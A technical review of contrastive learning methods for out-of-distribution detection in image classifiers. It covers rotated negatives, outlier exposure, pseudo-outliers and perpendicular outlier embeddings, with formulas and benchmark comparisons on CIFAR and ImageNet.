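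With the basic score applied to a single copy of each test image, the fully trained CSI network reaches 91.3%, so about half of the 6.4-point gain comes from training and half from the more elaborate score. Training's share may be slightly larger, because the SimCLR figure probably averages over several random alterations of each test image, as the paper's scores normally do.

Rotated negatives don't improve the features for classification. When CSI and SimCLR are both trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reaches 90.2% accuracy on CSI's features and 90.5% on SimCLR's.

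Rotated images are not always necessary for good detection. When trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels and tested against CIFAR-100, CSI reaches 89.2% with rotated images and SSD reaches 90.6% without them. SSD used a larger network, so rotation may still have helped CSI, but a larger network and a different score can apparently make up for not using it.

Some pairs of classes also remain difficult. A CSI network trained on cats separates them from dogs with an AUROC of only 67.0%. A network trained on trucks reaches 72.3% against cars, but one trained on cars reaches 95.0% against trucks.

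### Combining rotations with class labels

When class labels are available, CSI gives every image a joint label that combines its class and rotation. Ten classes and four rotations produce 40 labels, and the supervised contrastive loss treats each as a class. The loss pulls two upright cups together and pushes an upright cup away from both an upside-down cup and an upright clock. Because the joint labels already separate the rotations, CSI drops the rotation classifier.

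After training, Tack and colleagues fit a linear classifier for the original classes and use MSP as the score. A slower version predicts joint labels for class and angle. It rotates the test image to each of the four angles, takes the class logits for that angle, averages them across angles and applies softmax.

On ImageNet-30, plain supervised contrastive training averages about 90% AUROC over the eight outlier sets. Joint labels raise the average to 93.6%, and the slower version reaches 95.0%. AUROC improves on all eight sets, although each figure comes from one training run.

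On CIFAR-10, joint labels raise AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 88.6% to 90.5%, and the slower version reaches 92.2%. Against house numbers, joint labels alone lower AUROC from 97.3% to 96.5%.

### Why rotation fails on textures

Many textures have no clear top or bottom, unlike most photographs of cats and trucks. Tack and colleagues trained on textures and used textile images as outliers. Plain SimCLR could not distinguish rotated textures from the originals (an OOD-ness of 50.6%), but it could detect added noise (75.7%). Treating rotated images as negatives lowered AUROC from 70.3% to 65.9%, while treating noisy images as negatives raised it to 80.1%.

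A transformation is suitable as a negative only if its results are rare in the training distribution. If rotated textures are as common as upright ones, the rotation classifier can only guess or memorise individual training images, and the contrastive loss pushes apart images that are equally typical of the training data. Steel surfaces and aerial photographs raise the same problem. A dataset can also meet the condition for only some of its images. A cup looks odd on its side, but a round clock without numerals looks much the same after a quarter turn.

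A rare transformation isn't necessarily useful to repel. Blurred photographs are unusual in CIFAR-10, yet repelling them adds only 1.3 points. An encoder can probably detect blur from sharpness alone. To detect that a truck has been rotated, it needs some representation of the truck's parts and their arrangement, which also helps it distinguish trucks from other objects.

### Pulling familiar images together

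CSI without labels makes every upright cup repel every other upright cup. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unilaterally Aggregated Contrastive Learning with Hierarchical Augmentation for Anomaly Detection*, argue that this hinders detection, which needs the familiar images to form a compact group. Their method, UniCon-HA, makes all the upright images attract one another, while each rotated copy attracts only its own second view and repels everything else. This pulls the upright cups towards one point, but telling the rotated cups apart should still require detailed features.

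Two other parts of UniCon-HA concern the strength of the augmentations:

- A severe crop of a cup photograph may show only the table. UniCon-HA measures each view's average similarity to the other familiar views and gives dissimilar views less weight when pulling the group together.
- The loss acts at several depths of the network, with mild alterations for the early layers and stronger ones for the later layers. The early layers represent simple properties, so they get the easier task.

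UniCon-HA reaches 95.4% on one-class CIFAR-10 and 93.2% on ImageNet-30, compared with 94.3% and 91.6% for CSI. Its score is only the nearest cosine, again averaged over altered copies of the test image. Its networks trained for 2,048 epochs and CSI's for 1,000, so longer training may explain some of the difference.

The ablation, which leaves out rotation prediction, shows how much each part adds:

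| Version | One-class CIFAR-10 | All of CIFAR-10, no labels | All of CIFAR-10, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images contrasted individually | 92.4 | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| Familiar images attract | 94.8 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Loss also at earlier layers | 95.1 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Less weight on severe alterations | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.2 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing which images attract. Adjusting the strength of the augmentations adds 0.6 points in the one-class test and 1.5 with labels. The rotation classifier no longer helps, since adding it back to the final one-class version gives 95.3%. With auxiliary outliers, UniCon-HA reaches 96.9% on one-class CIFAR-10, whereas Tack and colleagues found that such outliers made CSI worse.

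### Detection without rotated negatives

In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2023) object to using rotated images as negatives because doing so assumes too much about the data. They trained plain SimCLR for thousands of epochs and found that detection peaked within the first few hundred, then got worse. Classification accuracy stayed nearly constant, but the embeddings kept spreading over the sphere.

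Their remedy is to scale the encoder's features to length one before they enter the projection head, as well as scaling the head's output. They also applied this to SimSiam, a method that trains on matching pairs and has no negatives at all. These are AUROCs on one-class CIFAR-10, with and without outliers mixed into the training data:

| Training | Clean data | 10% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.3 | 65.6 |
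| SimCLR with scaled features | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| SimCLR with rotated negatives | 90.7 | 79.6 |
| SimCLR with both | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| SimSiam with scaled features | 91.7 | 86.3 |

Rotated negatives add about four points on clean data whether or not the features are scaled, so rotation and scaling seem to help in different ways. But SimSiam scores nearly as well without rotated images, and it does best when the training data contain outliers. On clean pictures of clothing, rotated negatives add less than a point to SimCLR, which already scores about 95%.

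Avoiding CSI's elaborate score also saves a lot of computation. Yousef and colleagues count 160 passes through the network per test image for CSI. Their scaled SimSiam adds up scores from several layers and reaches 92.5% with one pass. CSI falls from 94.1% to 92.2% when it averages over 4 random alterations instead of 40.

### Augmentation choice in other settings

Ordinary classifiers train on augmented images too, and stronger augmentations don't reliably improve detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection scores on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. Average detection improved as classification accuracy rose to 76.2%, the standard network's level, then declined slightly at higher accuracies.

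MixUp, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, were among the harmful recipes. Krumpl and colleagues found that both compress the features and make familiar images and outliers overlap more. They hurt scores based on the network's outputs more than scores based on the geometry of its features. Most of these networks did not use contrastive training, so the study is only indirect evidence about which images should attract or repel.

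For contrastive training on sensor recordings, *TS-OOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.76 on one dataset when the augmentation changed the signal's magnitude, but 0.61 when it added jitter. *What makes a good data augmentation for few-shot unsupervised image anomaly detection?* (2023) found that the choice of augmentation made no significant difference to detectors of industrial defects, and that combining several did not necessarily help. How much the augmentation matters seems to depend on the data and the detector, so a ranking of augmentations on CIFAR-10 may not hold for images from a factory camera.

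### Comparing a test image with its own altered copies

Augmentations can also provide a detection score. An encoder trained with SimCLR may match altered copies of unfamiliar photographs less well than copies of familiar ones. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, make $n=50$ altered copies of each test image and compute two averages:

$$m_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(z_i,z_j), \qquad m_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{n^2|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\sum_{i,j}\cos(z_i,z_j^{v})$$

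Here $z_i$ is the embedding of the test image's $i$-th copy, $V$ is a set of 300 familiar images not used in training, and $z_j^v$ is the embedding of the $j$-th copy of image $v$. The score is $m_{\text{in}}+\gamma m_{\text{out}}$, where $\gamma$ is chosen without any outliers so that both terms vary equally over familiar images.

The copies differ only by flips and moderate crops, not by the colour changes used in training. Tack and colleagues likewise found that moderate crops work slightly better than fully random ones at test time.

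With ImageNet as the familiar data, CADet reaches an AUROC of 82.3% on ImageNet-O, where SSD had scored below chance, and 83.4% on plants from iNaturalist. A Mahalanobis score on an ordinary supervised network reaches 80.2% and 89.5%. CADet does about as well on average without using class labels.

However, agreement between the copies contributes little to detecting new classes. It averages 0.972 for familiar images, 0.969 for ImageNet-O and 0.967 for iNaturalist, differences of at most about half a standard deviation. Similarity to other familiar images is more informative, especially on ImageNet-O, where it falls from 0.321 to 0.275. Agreement between copies is much better at revealing adversarial images, which an attacker has subtly changed to mislead a classifier, because it drops by about two standard deviations or more for them.

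Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that CADet does poorly on iNaturalist because the dataset's backgrounds resemble ImageNet's. Two crops of a photograph usually share a background, so contrastive training trains the encoder to represent it. They suggest altering the background during training so that the encoder learns to ignore it, but the detector would then miss images in which only the background is unusual.

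## Adding outliers as negatives to the supervised contrastive loss

Rotated photographs are only a substitute for outliers. Outlier exposure uses real photographs of unfamiliar things, and the simplest way to use them in contrastive training is to add them to the batch. Tack and colleagues tried this with CSI and report in a footnote, without giving numbers, that detection got worse. Their explanation is that the contrastive loss also trains the network to tell the outliers apart from one another, which detection doesn't need.

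### How outliers compete with one another

Suppose a batch contains two outliers, a street sign and a traffic light, along with the usual cups and clocks. SimCLR treats a view of the street sign like any other anchor, pulling it towards the sign's other view and pushing it away from everything else. If the sign has cosine similarity 0.7 with the traffic light, 0.3 with a clock and 0.1 with a cup, then at CSI's temperature of 0.5 the traffic light receives 57% of the push on these three negatives, and only 43% separates the sign from the familiar objects.

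To see what to remove, write $s_{oa}$ for the cosine between an outlier view $o$ and another view $a$, and $o'$ for the other view of the same outlier. The SimCLR loss for $o$ is

$$\ell_o = -\frac{s_{oo'}}{\tau} + \log\Big(\sum_{i\in \text{ID}} e^{s_{oi}/\tau} + \sum_{a\in \text{OOD}} e^{s_{oa}/\tau}\Big)$$

where the second sum covers all outlier views except $o$ itself. Deleting the pull towards $o'$ and the sum over outliers leaves

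$$\log \sum_{i\in \text{ID}} e^{s_{oi}/\tau}$$

This depends only on how similar the outlier is to familiar images, so the distance between two street signs doesn't affect it. Tack and colleagues don't report testing such a version, so their explanation of the failure is plausible but unconfirmed.

### The OPSupCon loss

Seifi and colleagues base their method, OPSupCon, on this expression. They apply SupCon to the familiar images only and add three terms. In the formulas, $z$ is the projection head's output and $f$ is the encoder's features, both scaled to length one. The superscripts $I$ and $O$ mark familiar images and outliers, and $N^I$ and $N^O$ are the number of each.

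The prototype term gives each class a trainable unit vector $\theta_c$ and pulls the class's features towards it:

$$\mathcal{L}_E^P = -\frac{1}{N^I}\sum_{i=1}^{N^I} f_i^I\cdot\theta_{y_i}$$

For fixed features, the best $\theta_c$ is the class's average feature vector, scaled to length one. This term does not keep the classes apart, since it would reach its minimum of −1 even if every image's feature vector and every prototype pointed in the same direction. SupCon prevents that collapse, because identical features would give identical outputs from the projection head.

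The head outlier term is the expression derived above, averaged over outliers:

$$\mathcal{L}_H^O = \frac{1}{N^O}\sum_{o\in \text{OOD}}\log\sum_{i\in \text{ID}} e^{z_o^O\cdot z_i^I/\tau}$$

At a temperature of 0.1, if an outlier image of a street sign has cosine similarity 0.7 to a clock, 0.3 to a cup and 0.1 to a chair, 98% of the repulsion is between the street sign and the clock. The term therefore mainly lowers an outlier's similarity to the nearest in-distribution image.

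The encoder outlier term does the same with the $C$ prototypes in place of individual images:

$$\mathcal{L}_E^O = \frac{1}{N^O}\sum_{i=1}^{N^O}\frac{1}{C}\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_i^O\cdot\theta_c/\tau}$$

This term is the most closely related to detection, since OPSupCon scores a test image by its largest dot product with a prototype. Neither outlier term sets a target direction for the outliers. The full loss is

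$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SupCon}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_H^O + \alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_E^P + \mathcal{L}_E^O)$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ and, for real outliers, $\gamma = 1$. Because the encoder outlier term also contains the factor $1/C$, its overall weight is only 0.01 with ten classes and 0.001 with a hundred. The head outlier term has a weight of 1 in both cases.

Seifi and colleagues first train a ResNet-18 with SupCon for 500 epochs, then fine-tune it with the full loss for another 50. For auxiliary outliers, they use DTD's texture photographs, a much smaller collection than the 80 Million Tiny Images that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

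### Pseudo-outliers from mixed features

OPSupCon can also make its own outliers. For each familiar image $i$, it finds the most similar feature vector $j$ from a different class and mixes the two:

$$f_i^O = \lambda f_i^I + (1-\lambda) f_j^I$$

The weight $\lambda$ is sampled anew each time from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. Choosing the nearest neighbour from another class puts the mixture where two classes are close together. Seifi and colleagues give the example of a driving system trained to recognise pedestrians and vehicles but not motorcyclists, whose features may fall between the two.

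The mixtures skip the encoder, so making them takes almost no compute. They pass through the projection head, where the head outlier term pushes them away from familiar images with $\gamma = 0.5$. This version doesn't use the encoder outlier term.

The distribution of $\lambda$ is wide enough that about 14% of draws lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The resulting mixture is then nearly identical to the features of a real training image, but the loss still treats it as an outlier.

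Mixtures also can't move away from familiar features as freely as real outliers can. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.5, the point halfway between them has a cosine of 0.87 with each. Even if they are perpendicular, that cosine is 0.71. Training can lower the loss by moving the classes apart or by changing how the head maps the space between them. Seifi and colleagues observe that the known classes become more compact and the mixtures harder to distinguish from familiar features, so they recommend only a few epochs of this training. In their plots, real textures also move away from the classes, although the only outliers used in training were mixtures.

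### How much the outliers add

The FPR95 figures below are averages over ten outlier sets. The last column gives AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.02 | 69.67 | 79.16 |
| SupCon and prototypes, no outliers | 14.49 | 55.43 | 73.12 |
| OPSupCon with textures | 12.01 | 50.97 | 71.01 |
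| OPSupCon with mixed features | 13.52 | 51.29 | 73.11 |

Most of the improvement comes from switching from cross-entropy to SupCon with prototypes. On CIFAR-10, this switch lowers FPR95 by 8.5 points, and training on textures as outliers lowers it by another 2.5. On CIFAR-100, the reductions are 14.2 and 4.5 points.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 measures the effect of each outlier term. Fine-tuning with only SupCon and the prototype term gives 14.46%, about the same as without fine-tuning. Adding the head outlier term lowers this to 12.45%, and adding the encoder outlier term as well lowers it to 12.01%. The encoder term's 0.4-point improvement is consistent with its small weight, but it could also be due to chance, since Seifi and colleagues don't report variation across training runs.

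Outliers can help much more when the network detects out-of-distribution inputs poorly without them. For a larger ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, training with SupCon and prototypes alone gave an average FPR95 of 71.2%, and adding textures as outliers reduced it to 45.2%. The network trained without outliers classified 99.8% of handwritten digits as familiar, while the one trained with textures classified 8.6% as familiar. On CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-50 already did well, textures lowered FPR95 only from 12.9% to 11.4%.

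### Textures in both training and testing

DTD supplies the training outliers and is also one of the ten test sets. Seifi and colleagues don't mention reserving any of its images for testing. This departs from the usual practice. *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (2023) and *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) both describe outlier exposure as keeping training and test outliers separate. Even if OPSupCon used different DTD images for training and testing, both sets would contain textures, the same kind of outlier.

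Leaving DTD out of the averages changes the comparison between real outliers and mixtures:

| Average FPR95 without DTD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 14.5 | 54.2 |
| Textures | 12.8 | 50.9 |
| Mixed features | 13.2 | 51.0 |

Both kinds of outlier still help, but the advantage of real textures over mixtures shrinks from 1.5 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly disappears on CIFAR-100.

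The same overlap affects the comparison of training outliers. In a shorter experiment on CIFAR-10, Seifi and colleagues compared textures with Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Average FPR95 was 19.5% with textures, 21.8% with Tiny ImageNet and 23.5% without outliers. They conclude that textures work better because they don't represent specific objects. But both collections were among the six test sets. On the other four, the average was 18.9% with textures, 19.4% with Tiny ImageNet and 21.2% without outliers, so textures were better than Tiny ImageNet by only half a percentage point.

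### Comparison with other ways of using outliers

Seifi and colleagues report that, with this shorter training schedule, OPSupCon lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 22.8 points compared with earlier methods. But their table also includes a much stronger competitor, LogitNorm, which scales the logits to a fixed length during training and uses no outliers. Its FPR95 is 25.9%, only 6.5 points higher than OPSupCon's 19.5%.

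The table's average AUROCs for ordinary outlier exposure (75.6%) and MSP without outliers (88.7%) come from the first OpenOOD benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' later version, outlier exposure reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, where OPSupCon averages 93.8% after full training. This leaves little evidence that OPSupCon improves on outlier exposure, but it doesn't show that outlier exposure is better, because the two studies used different training outliers.

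A closer comparison uses the same textures to fine-tune the network's energy, defined as $-\log\sum_c e^{a_c}$ for logits $a_c$. Energy is low when at least one logit is high. The fine-tuning lowers energy for familiar images and raises it for outliers. Starting from a cross-entropy network, this gives an average FPR95 of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 63.0% on CIFAR-100, both worse than OPSupCon. Starting from the SupCon network, it gives 25.0% and 53.2%, and the CIFAR-10 result is much worse than that of the SupCon network without fine-tuning. But with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three approaches are within half a point of one another.

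### Near outliers become harder to detect

A network trained on CIFAR-100 is worse at recognising CIFAR-10 images as outliers when trained with OPSupCon than with cross-entropy. AUROC falls from 79.2% to 71.0%. SupCon and prototypes account for six of those eight points, and training on textures accounts for the other two. Adding mixed features does not lower AUROC further. With the larger ResNet-50, AUROC also falls, from 82.5% to 72.1% when trained without outliers and to 69.5% when trained with textures.

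This is consistent with the earlier results for compact classes. Making classes compact may discard the details that distinguish a familiar pickup truck from an unfamiliar truck. Training with textures can't restore these details, because a network can separate bark or woven cloth from trucks without learning anything about kinds of truck. Not all near outliers become harder to detect, though. On Tiny ImageNet, the ResNet-18's AUROC rises from 80.6% with cross-entropy to 82.7% with textures.

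### Outliers as negatives only

Outliers can also enter the loss without serving as anchors. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this design for training sets with some rare classes. They worked with a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has 100 times as many images as its rarest. Outlier exposure produced more false alarms on this dataset than on balanced data, because the features of rare classes overlapped with those of outliers. When set to catch 95% of outliers, the detector wrongly flagged 34.8% of familiar images after training on the unbalanced data, compared with 14.6% after training on balanced data.

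Their method, PASCL, keeps outlier exposure and adds a contrastive loss for images $i$ from rare classes:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in \text{rare},\,a\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}+\sum_{o\in \text{OOD}}e^{z_i\cdot z_o/\tau}}$$

The outliers appear only in the denominator, so they repel rare-class images and have no effect on one another. Wang and colleagues leave common-class images out of this loss because, they reason, these images are already easy to separate from outliers and would draw the training away from the rare classes.

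In OPSupCon's head outlier term, the softmax weights over familiar images sum to one, so the total push on an outlier's cosines is always $1/\tau$, however far away the outlier is. In PASCL, the softmax includes the anchor's positives as well as the outliers, so the push on an outlier weakens as its cosine with the anchor falls. At a temperature of 0.1, with one positive at cosine 0.9 and no other negatives, an outlier at cosine 0.5 has a softmax weight of 1.8%. At cosine 0.1, the weight is 0.03%, and the push is almost zero.

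Wang and colleagues also tried treating all outliers as one additional class, whose members attract one another. The table shows AUROC against house numbers, with the standard deviation over six runs:

| Contrastive loss added to outlier exposure | Unbalanced CIFAR-10 | Unbalanced CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 ± 1.0 | 77.6 ± 3.3 |
| All classes, outliers attract | 95.3 ± 1.6 | 78.1 ± 2.1 |
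| All classes, outliers only repel | 94.9 ± 1.4 | 79.5 ± 2.4 |
| Rare classes, outliers attract | 95.0 ± 1.3 | 79.5 ± 1.8 |
| Rare classes, outliers only repel | 96.6 ± 0.9 | 80.2 ± 2.2 |

Removing the attraction between outliers helps in three of the four comparisons, but only the 1.6-point gain for rare classes on CIFAR-10 is larger than the standard deviations across runs. PASCL's advantage over outlier exposure is also larger when the outliers are house numbers than it is on average. Averaged over six outlier sets, PASCL's AUROC is 1.2 points higher than outlier exposure's on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-100.

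### Outliers as a single class

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, deliberately make outliers attract. Their method, PSA, addresses a practical problem with auxiliary outliers, which is that a large collection of unlabelled pictures usually includes some familiar objects. Pushing all the pictures away would push away some unlabelled cups and clocks too. PSA sorts the collection while it trains:

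1. The network trains on labelled images for 30 epochs.
2. PSA computes the negative energy of each labelled image and sets two thresholds from these values. For CIFAR-10, 90% of labelled images score below the upper threshold and 30% below the lower one.
3. An unlabelled image above the upper threshold joins the class the network predicts for it. One below the lower threshold becomes an outlier. PSA sets aside the rest for that epoch.
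4. The network trains with cross-entropy, outlier exposure and a SupCon loss in which all selected outliers form one class.
5. After 200 epochs, PSA fixes its selection and trains the network again on the chosen images.

With CIFAR-10 as the labelled data and Tiny ImageNet as the mixed collection, 92.9% of the samples selected as outliers were outliers. FPR95 averaged 13.1% over six test sets. Tiny ImageNet is also one of those test sets, so the average has a similar weakness to OPSupCon's.

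Outlier exposure contributes much more than the contrastive loss. Removing outlier exposure from the second round of training raises FPR95 to 29.0%, whereas removing the contrastive loss raises it only to 14.7%. Including the outliers in the contrastive loss still seems worthwhile. Over three runs, FPR95 was 15.8% (standard deviation 0.1) with SupCon applied only to familiar images and 12.9% (standard deviation 0.2) with the outliers added as one class.

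Peng and colleagues then grouped the outliers into 5, 10 or 20 clusters and treated each cluster as a separate class, so the network had to separate outliers from one another. FPR95 rose slightly, to between 13.6% and 13.8%. This is the most direct evidence for Tack and colleagues' explanation, but the increase is less than a percentage point and doesn't grow steadily with the number of clusters. Peng and colleagues also didn't test a version in which outliers neither attract nor repel one another, so the experiment can't show whether PSA's treatment of outliers is better than OPSupCon's.

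### When the pseudo-outliers are unsuitable

A contrastive outlier term can do harm if the artificial outliers are poor. In *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025) study the case where all the training images belong to one familiar class. Like Yousef and colleagues, they object to rotated negatives, and one of their test sets contains satellites, which have no usual orientation.

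Their method, PLUME, takes features $x$ from a fixed network trained on ImageNet and perturbs them:

$$\tilde{x} = (I + \alpha\beta^\top)\,x = x + (\beta^\top x)\,\alpha$$

A second network outputs the vectors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each image, and a penalty keeps $\beta$ close to zero so that the change stays small. A small classifier learns to separate original features from perturbed ones, and the contrastive term acts on its embeddings. As in PASCL, only familiar images are anchors, and the pseudo-outliers appear only in the denominator.

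On one-class CIFAR-10, the value of the contrastive term depended entirely on the perturbation. The figures are AUROC:

| Perturbation | Without contrastive term | With contrastive term |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise | 77.5 | 73.7 |
| Learned scaling and shifting of each feature | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| PLUME's linear change | 76.8 | 83.4 |

Hermary and colleagues suggest that the first two perturbations don't follow the structure of the feature space, so contrasting them with real features gives the classifier a misleading training signal. Without the contrastive term, Gaussian noise did slightly better than PLUME's perturbation, so a pseudo-outlier that works for ordinary classification may not work as a contrastive negative.

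The absolute figures are probably optimistic, because the team kept the training epoch with the best AUROC on the evaluation data and the ImageNet features already reflected many of the kinds of animals and vehicles used as outliers. On the satellites, where the outliers were pieces of debris, PLUME reached 77%, against 69% for an earlier method that perturbs the images themselves.

### Using length instead of direction

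*Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Le-Gia and Ahn, 2023) uses the length of the embedding before scaling to bring outliers into SimCLR. Lengths can separate familiar images from outliers without comparing outliers with each other, which avoids the problem Tack and colleagues described.

CSI had already used the fact that familiar images have longer embeddings in its score. Le-Gia and Ahn tracked embedding lengths during ordinary contrastive training. The embeddings of both familiar images and outliers grew longer for a few epochs and then gradually shrank, with those of familiar images ending up longer. Perpendicular steps tend to lengthen an embedding, so they can explain only the growth at the start of training.

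They offer a theorem about alignment instead. Suppose the unscaled embeddings of one photograph's views follow a normal distribution whose mean has length $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ along the direction of the mean. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the expected cosine between two views is at most

$$\big(2\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)-1\big)^2$$

The limit is 0.47 when $\mu = \sigma$ and 0.91 when $\mu = 2\sigma$, so views can match well only if their mean is long compared with their spread. Training enforces this for familiar photographs but not for outliers. However, a network could also raise the ratio $\mu/\sigma$ by reducing the spread, so the theorem doesn't fully explain why familiar embeddings are longer.

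Le-Gia and Ahn's method can use either real outliers or strongly altered training images. They report that it works on aerial and microscope images, where contrastive detectors usually perform poorly, and that it helps even when the outliers are not very diverse.

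## Making outlier embeddings perpendicular to the class directions

Losses such as OPSupCon's push outliers away from the known classes without setting a target position for them. On a sphere, an outlier can't keep moving away from every class, because moving away from one eventually brings it closer to another. If the classes are evenly spread, the best position is perpendicular to all of them.

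### The lowest cosines an outlier can have

Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$ be class prototypes of length one that sum to zero, and let $z$ be an outlier's embedding, also of length one. Write $s_c = z^\top\mu_c$ for its cosine with class $c$. Then

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c = z^\top \sum_{c=1}^{C}\mu_c = 0$$

An outlier with a negative cosine to one class must therefore have a positive cosine to another. So an outlier's largest cosine is never below zero, and it is zero only if all its cosines are zero.

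Evenly spread prototypes always sum to zero. If every pair has cosine $-1/(C-1)$, the squared length of the sum is

$$C + C(C-1)\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{C-1}\Big) = 0$$

The encoder outlier term of Seifi and colleagues penalises the logarithm of $\sum_c e^{s_c/\tau}$. The exponential function is convex, so the average of the $e^{s_c/\tau}$ is at least the exponential of the average cosine, which is $e^0 = 1$. This gives

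$$\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{s_c/\tau} \;\geq\; \log C$$

The two sides are equal only when all the cosines are equal, and cosines that sum to zero can only be equal if each is zero. So for prototypes that sum to zero, this term is lowest when the outlier is perpendicular to every class.

Suppose the prototypes for cups, chairs and clocks lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If a street sign's embedding must lie in the same plane, its best position is halfway between two prototypes, where its cosines are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. At a temperature of 0.1, the penalty is 5.69. With a third dimension, the embedding can be perpendicular to the plane. All three cosines are then zero, and the penalty falls to 1.10.

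With more classes, the extra dimension lowers the largest cosine by less. Among ten evenly spread classes, the point directly opposite one class has a cosine of only 0.11 with each of the other nine. But there are only ten such points, so varied outliers would all have to be embedded near them. A network with 128 features has 119 dimensions perpendicular to the ten classes.

If the prototypes don't sum to zero, an outlier can sometimes have a negative cosine with every class. For example, with three prototypes at right angles to one another, the direction opposite their average has a cosine of −0.58 with each, and the penalty falls to −4.67. A direction with a negative cosine with every prototype exists unless some weighted average of the prototypes, with no negative weights, is zero. Trained prototypes can easily allow such a direction. CIDER's ten CIFAR-10 prototypes are 87.5 degrees apart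 on average, and if every pair were exactly that far apart, an outlier could be 112 degrees from all ten.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers also tend to spread their classes evenly. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that this happens late in training, after the network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly. They called the pattern neural collapse. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, describe it as four related changes:

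1. The features of each class shrink towards the class average. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) writes this as $\Sigma_W \to 0$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features around their class averages.
2. Measured from the average of all features, the class averages have equal lengths, and every pair has cosine $-1/(C-1)$.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's average.
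4. The classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

Collapsed features vary in only $C-1$ dimensions, and the class weights sum to zero, so the argument above applies to the weights as well as to prototypes. But neural collapse, like the contrastive losses, doesn't determine where outlier embeddings lie.

### The separation loss

Wu and colleagues use outliers to fill the dimensions that the classes leave free. Their separation loss is the average absolute cosine between an outlier's features $z$ and the class weights $w_c$, all scaled to length one:

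$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lvert z^\top w_c\rvert$$

A clustering loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clu}} = -z^\top w_y$, pulls each familiar image's features towards the weight of its correct class $y$. The full objective adds both to cross-entropy and outlier exposure:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clu}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}\big]$$

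with $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$.

When the weights sum to zero and spare dimensions exist, the separation loss and Seifi and colleagues' penalty have the same minimum, but they differ when there is no spare dimension. In the three-class plane, the separation loss is 0.67 both for an outlier exactly on a class direction and for one halfway between two. Its lowest value, 0.58, is only 30 degrees from a class direction. Without a spare dimension, the separation loss can therefore push outliers towards a class.

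At test time, Wu and colleagues add the mean absolute cosine to MSP:

$$S(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x) + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lvert z^\top w_c\rvert$$

The second term is usually small. When features point exactly along one of ten evenly spread class weights, it adds 0.2 to the score, and with a hundred classes it adds 0.02. Replacing this score with MSP alone raises FPR95 from 2.49% to 2.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.47% to 29.96% on CIFAR-100, so almost all the benefit comes from training.

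### Comparison with outlier exposure

For the CIFAR experiments, Wu and colleagues took a partly trained Wide ResNet and trained it for 50 more epochs with 300,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. They added the two feature losses only for the second half, to give the features time to collapse. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned ready-made networks for five epochs with outliers from a larger version of ImageNet. These are average FPR95 figures:

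| Training set and network | Outlier exposure | With both feature losses |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.36 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 37.77 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.66 | 56.73 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 57.51 | 56.88 |

Half of the CIFAR-100 improvement comes from images of house numbers, where FPR95 falls from 38.7% to 18.0%. On textures, it falls by only 1.4 points. Over five runs, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 averaged 36.3% with outlier exposure and 29.5% with the full method, so the typical gain is closer to seven points than eight. When Wu and colleagues replaced outlier exposure with energy fine-tuning, adding the feature losses still lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 42.3% to 36.0%.

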